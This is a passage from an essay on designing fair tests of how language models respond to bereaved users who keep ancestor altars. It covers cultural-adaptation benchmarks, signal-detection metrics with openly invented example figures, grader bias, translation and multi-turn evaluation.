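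The rest of VITAL tests whether a model can adopt a value it is given and whether its answers match the spread of opinion in surveys. *VISPA* (2026) proposes another way to make models pluralistic but uses the same three measures.

For grief, OvertonBench has a better method than VITAL because it asks the people who hold a view whether they feel represented. A reply that mentions "tradition" might pass VITAL's checker, but a woman who thinks she has a duty to burn incense for her late mother may not feel represented by it.

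### Why coverage isn't enough

Suppose people see the altar in one of three ways, as a healthy bond, a duty, or a failure to move on. A reply to B (impaired) that explains all three views well would score 1.0 on coverage, even if it never mentions that she can't work. A reply that says the altar doesn't sound like the problem and that she should see a doctor might cover only one view and score 0.33. The second reply is much better for her, because she asked whether something was wrong with her. Coverage is a suitable measure when a student asks what people think about household altars.

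Training a model to maximise coverage could make this worse by giving a grieving person more text to read. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model without a reward for keeping its perspectives distinct, its replies kept getting longer, because longer replies covered more views. Adding the reward stopped the growth.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends measuring validity alongside coverage. Validity is the share of a reply's views that people actually hold. If people hold four views and a reply lists those four plus four that nobody holds, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 0.5. Measuring validity would catch a model that pads its replies with invented opinions, but not the reply that overlooks B's condition, since people do hold all three views in that reply.

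### How CCBENCH tests for hidden customs

CCBENCH asks a question closer to the altar case: does a model adapt to this particular person? Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, built it in five steps:

1. *Customs.* They took health customs and the values behind them from profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.
2. *Personas.* They invented ten people for each culture and randomly decided which values each person held, scoring a value +1 if the person held it and −1 if not. A persona follows a custom if the average score of the values behind it is above zero, avoids it if the average is below zero, and is neutral if it is exactly zero. Hesitating to ask questions, for example, is an Afghan custom in the profiles, based on respect for authority and on politeness. A persona with both values follows it, one with neither avoids it,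 and one with a single value is neutral.
3. *Hidden cues.* They generated 18 earlier conversations between each persona and GPT-5.2. They removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept hints, such as a greeting or a mention of halal food.
4. *Questions.* They gave the tested model these conversations, followed by one of 52 real questions from health forums. With 60 personas, that makes 3,120 combinations.
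5. *Checklists.* For every custom the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a reply should take this into account. It then marked which recommendations each reply satisfied.

The follow rate is how often replies adapt to a custom the persona follows, and the avoid rate is how often they adapt to a persona's wish to avoid one. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two rates (twice their product divided by their sum). It is low if either rate is low, so a model can't score well by adapting to only one kind of persona.

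When GPT-5.2 had access to the earlier conversations, its avoid rate was 51.7% and its follow rate was 6.5%. The average of these rates is 29.1%, but their harmonic mean is 11.5%. Without the conversations, its avoid rate was still 47.3%, so most of its apparent skill with people who avoid their culture's customs came from replies that would have left those customs out anyway. Even when the researchers told it exactly which customs each persona followed, its follow rate rose only to 22.2%.

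The same thing could happen with an altar. A model that never brings up ancestor rites would give C (unwilling) a reply she likes without understanding anything about her. Testers would need A (well) to find out whether the model can respond to the rite seriously.

The exact CCBENCH figures deserve some caution. Two people who checked 50 replies agreed with each other 74% of the time, but GPT-5.2, the grader, agreed with them 64% and 62% of the time. GPT-5.2 also took part in the earlier conversations, wrote the checklists and was one of the models tested. The gap between its follow and avoid rates is probably too large for the grader to have caused, but a stricter or more lenient grader could change both rates considerably.

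CCBENCH also doesn't measure when a model should stop accommodating a custom. Its Burmese customs include putting off care until an illness is severe, and its Chinese ones include stopping prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade. A good reply might acknowledge such a habit and explain why it is risky. But the score rewards a reply for fitting the persona, whether or not the persona is well. A test for grief has to measure both how well a reply fits the mourner's customs and how well the mourner is doing.

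### Sixteen versions of one message

A, B and C all keep an altar, so they can't show whether a model is reacting to the altar or to something else. Testers could start with a short message from a woman whose mother died two years ago and vary four details:

- *Practice.* Each morning she lights incense at an altar and talks to her mother, or she has a coffee on the balcony.
- *Impairment.* She works, sleeps and sees her friends, or she can't work and finds life pointless.
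- *Cultural cues.* She mentions an aunt in Huế, or she gives no hint of where her family comes from.
- *Her own stance.* She is content with how she mourns, or she wants to change it. If she has an altar, she wants to give it up. If she doesn't, she wants to start some regular rite.

This gives 16 versions, all ending with the question "Is something wrong with me?" The messages without the altar mention coffee so that the altar messages aren't longer and aren't the only ones to describe a daily routine.

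One story isn't enough, since a model's replies might depend on an odd phrase in it. Fifty stories, with different deaths, ages and families, would give 800 messages. Some stories could replace the altar with a Catholic mass, a Korean *jesa* or a weekly talk at a grave.

### False alarms and hits

Graders would judge only whether each reply suggests that she may be ill. Recommending an assessment counts as suggesting it, but a general remark that a doctor can help if things get worse doesn't.

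The hit rate, *H*, is the share of impaired women whose reply suggests illness. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of unimpaired women whose reply does. Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals combine such rates in two formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The formulas treat the model as placing each message on a scale from well to ill and suggesting illness above some cut-off. On that scale, d′ is the distance between the average healthy message and the average impaired one, and c is the position of the cut-off. The model is slow to suggest illness if c is positive and quick to if c is negative. The formulas also assume that healthy and impaired messages are spread along the scale in the same bell-shaped way, which testers would have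 to check.

These results are invented:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No altar | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Altar | 0.95 | 0.32 | 2.11 | −0.59 |

Without an altar, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12. With an altar, they are 1.64 and −0.47, which gives 2.11. The model distinguishes illness from health equally well in both cases but labels altar-keepers ill more readily. Of 100 healthy women with an altar, 32 would read that they may be ill, compared with 10 of 100 without one.

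A tester who counted only correct answers would barely notice this. With equal numbers of healthy and impaired women, the model is right 85% of the time without an altar and 81.5% with one.

The lower cut-off also helps some people. The model correctly flags 95 out of 100 impaired women who keep an altar, but only 80 out of 100 who don't. If the developer raised the altar-keepers' cut-off to match the one for other women, the model would wrongly flag about 22 fewer of every 100 healthy altar-keepers, but miss about 15 more of every 100 impaired ones. Perhaps the lower cut-off should apply to everyone. That depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to suggest one wrongly, which the formulas can't determine. But whichever cut-off the developer prefers, keeping an altar is a poor reason to apply a different one.

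A lower cut-off for people who keep altars would be statistically sound if they were more often ill, but the research on continuing bonds gives no good reason to believe they are. The women in these messages also say whether they can work, which is much better evidence of illness than whether they burn incense.

Testers also need enough cases. With 100 healthy and 100 impaired women in each row, the difference of 22 percentage points in false alarms would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it would almost certainly be real. The difference in d′ would have a margin of about 0.65, so testers couldn't yet say that the model distinguishes illness equally well in both groups. Quadrupling the number of cases would halve the margin. Sending the same story to the model ten times wouldn't replace adding new cases, because all ten replies could reflect the same reaction to that story.

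Graders should also note what each reply treats as the sign of illness, because a bad reply that tells B her altar is the problem would still count as a hit.

### A model that approves of everything

If a model reassures everyone, *H* and *F* are both 0. Because z(0) is infinite, testers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total. With 100 women in each group, both rates become about 0.005, so d′ is 0 and c is 2.58, with or without an altar.

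This model never treats a rite as a symptom, and it treats altar-keepers exactly like everyone else. A test that measured only false alarms, or only the difference in c, would give the model a perfect score, even though the model would miss every woman in B's position.

A model that becomes too accepting only when there is an altar is more plausible and harder to detect. Suppose its results without an altar match the table, but with one, *H* falls to 0.30 and *F* to 0.02. False alarms almost disappear, which might please the developer, but the model now misses 70 of every 100 impaired women who keep an altar, compared with 20 of every 100 who don't. For altar-keepers, its d′ drops to 1.53 and its c rises to 1.29. A developer could produce this result by training a model on many examples like A and few like B.

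To pass, a model should have a high d′ and a hit rate above some minimum both with and without an altar, and its values of c should be similar in the two cases. The testers should choose these limits before they see any results.

### Does the reply follow her wishes?

The same messages can show whether a model supports what the woman wants. Testers could borrow the follow and avoid rates from CCBENCH, but apply them to her stated wishes instead of her culture's customs. Suppose the model supports 95% of the women who want to keep their altar, but only 20% of those who want to give it up. The average is 57.5%, which could make the model look mediocre but fair. The harmonic mean is lower, at 33%, because of the gap between the two rates, and reporting the rates separately shows that the model gives less support to women who want to give up their altar.

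The cultural cues help explain such a result. If the model supports 60% of the women who want to stop when they don't hint at their background, but 20% when they mention an aunt in Huế, it is applying its own assumption about what Vietnamese daughters should do.

A model can also follow a user's wishes too closely. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals what they believe. That may be harmless for A, who didn't ask for a survey of opinion. To check that it doesn't make the model miss illness, the test should include versions of B's message that say a good daughter *ought* to be unable to work. The hit rate shouldn't fall on those versions.

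### Who should write and grade the cases?

Mourners should write the first drafts of the test messages, because a developer's staff or a language model would probably have B describe her symptoms neatly, in words close to those of a diagnostic manual. A real person might complain about her brother for three paragraphs and mention at the end that she hasn't been to work since March.

People who practise the rites should then check whether the details are right and whether the practice is ordinary. The group should include monks and heads of families, but also people who may see the rite differently, such as the daughter-in-law who cooks for the ancestors or someone who has given it up.

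Clinicians should decide which women are impaired, ideally by reading each story with the altar removed so that their opinion of altars can't affect the answer key. But they would then miss a woman whose only sign of impairment is that she avoids the altar, so clinicians and practitioners would have to judge stories like hers together.

All three groups should grade the replies, but on different questions. Mourners can say whether a reply would make them feel judged and whether they would write back. Practitioners can check whether it describes the rite accurately and avoids speaking for the whole tradition. Clinicians can assess whether it notices impairment and responds properly to danger.

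Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers will want a model to do most of the grading. But a model's ratings can badly misplace one system even when the overall ranking is close to people's. In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's predicted ratings put eight models in a similar order overall to people's ratings, but moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first.

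A biased grader could make a fair model look biased. Suppose a model suggests illness to 10% of healthy women, whether or not they keep an altar. If the grader wrongly sees a suggestion of illness in one fifth of the harmless replies about altars, the false-alarm rate for altar-keepers will appear to be 28% instead of 10%. Testers should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions, separately for messages with and without an altar.

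### Reporting disagreement

The graders will disagree, sometimes for good reasons. Zhong and colleagues asked people which of two replies better reflected pluralistic values and found only weak agreement, with a kappa of 0.378 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). "Pluralistic" is vague, and narrower questions would help, but a monk and a psychiatrist who both understand the question may still answer it differently.

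Suppose a reply tells A that her rite is a healthy way of coping. In a hypothetical test, 90% of clinicians, 70% of mourners and 20% of practitioners approve of the reply. The practitioners who disapprove object that the offering is for her mother. The average across the three groups is 60%, the same as for another reply that 60% of each group approves of. The developer could probably fix the first reply by removing the phrase about coping, but would learn this only by looking at each group's figures separately.

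A model can predict a population's average answer correctly and still be wrong about every group in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer a certain answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is off by 60 percentage points on both, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct.

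Sorting graders by profession or culture could hide disagreements too, since two practitioners may disagree more than a practitioner and a clinician do. Testers could use the voting method from OvertonBench to find out who agrees with whom, which might place C and a retired monk in the same group. In that study, people approved of 85% of the statements written by others in their own group, compared with 49% of those written by outsiders.

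This would also fill a gap in the research. The survey, which covers work up to mid-October 2026, found no qualifying study that measured coverage of views separately by country or social group.

If clinicians can't agree whether a woman is impaired, her case shouldn't count towards *H* or *F*. Testers should still publish the excluded cases and the share of all cases they make up. Otherwise, testers could make the test look reliable by dropping the difficult cases.

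### Audits without an answer key

A tester can change one detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the reply changes. A tester can do this even for questions that nobody can write an answer key for, such as whether the woman's mother hears her, or whether a daughter who has stopped believing should still light the incense.

A tester could write messages in which a healthy woman talks to her dead mother at an altar, at a grave, in a letter or in her head. If the model recommends a counsellor in 5% of replies about letters and 25% of replies about altars, it is treating similar habits differently. The tester can see this without knowing how often the model should recommend one. In another pair of messages, the woman's partner and brother could swap opinions. The partner first says she should have moved on and the brother says she should continue, and in the second message they say the reverse.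 If the model agrees with the partner both times, its answer probably doesn't depend on what either of them said.

These comparisons can't detect a model that makes the same mistake everywhere, such as sending every mourner to a counsellor. Testers also have to choose which details shouldn't affect the reply, and people may dispute their choice. A devout Buddhist might say that an offering and a letter are different acts that deserve different replies. That is a good reason to compare only a narrow part of the reply, such as whether it suggests the mourner is ill.

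A developer could also study real conversations, if users agreed to it, and compare how often the model suggests illness to people who mention different rites. Real messages are less tidy than ones written for a test. But the developer wouldn't know which users were unwell, so a higher rate for one group might mean that the model is biased or that more people in that group were unwell.

### Translation

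Translating the messages can change what they reveal. In Vietnamese, the words for "I" and "you" usually depend on age and family relationship, so a translator has to decide how old the woman sounds and how she relates to the chatbot. The model has to make a similar choice when it replies. A form of address that seems cold or overfamiliar could lower the graders' ratings, even if the advice is the same as in English.

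A better test would have people write some stories in Vietnamese and others in English, then translate each set into the other language. If a model does worse on Vietnamese stories only when they are translations, the translation is the likely cause. If it does worse on stories originally written in Vietnamese, the problem is more serious.

Graders may also apply different standards in different languages. A reader in Hanoi might take a mention of a psychologist as a strong hint of illness, while a reader in Melbourne takes it as ordinary politeness. The same score may then mean different things, as with grief questionnaires. Comparing altar and no-altar messages within each language first is safer, since the same graders judge both.

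Many of the people the test is about will write in English. The woman in the altar case, for example, lives in Australia, and a model that does well in Vietnamese could still misread her if she writes in English.

### Long conversations

A single message that contains all the facts makes the task too easy. In a more realistic test, the woman would first mention only the altar and her partner's opinion. She would wait until her sixth message to say that she has stopped working, or say so only if asked. Testers could then record whether the model elicited this fact, how many questions that took, and whether it revised any earlier reassurance.

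Small error rates add up over a conversation. If each reply has a 3% chance of suggesting illness to a healthy woman, and the replies are independent, about 26% of healthy women will see such a suggestion at least once in ten replies. In practice the replies won't be independent, because a model that has called a woman's grief unhealthy may keep returning to the idea. So testers should grade the whole conversation as well as each reply.

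Some services also retain information from earlier chats, so testers could use hidden cues like those in CCBENCH. The woman could describe her altar in January, ask for a recipe in February and mention in March that she can't get out of bed. A good model would recognize the change in her without attributing it to the altar.

A test of this size would need another model to play the woman in most conversations. That model might confide more readily than a real mourner, which would make the tested model look more perceptive than it is. Bereaved volunteers should therefore play her in at least some conversations, using an invented story so that nobody has to relive their own loss.

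### What a pass would leave open

A model could pass all of these tests and still not help mourners. Graders judge whether a reply seems right, and they may be wrong about its effects. To learn whether a model helps, researchers would have to randomly assign bereaved people to different versions of it and follow them for months, measuring their grief, how well they manage daily life and whether those who needed treatment got it.

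Passing the test would also prove little about how a model handles mourning customs that the test leaves out. A model that has learned to ask warmly about someone's mother could upset a Navajo user who keeps to the tradition of not naming the dead, or mistake her silence for an inability to face the death.

Rare failures are hard to rule out. If a model responds properly to all 300 test messages from women at risk of suicide, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A model may also have been trained on the test and learned to recognise altar stories. Testers should keep some stories private and replace them regularly.

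Finally, the answer key is no more neutral than the idea of impairment it relies on. For example, a model would fail the test if it agreed with a family that expects a widow to withdraw for life.
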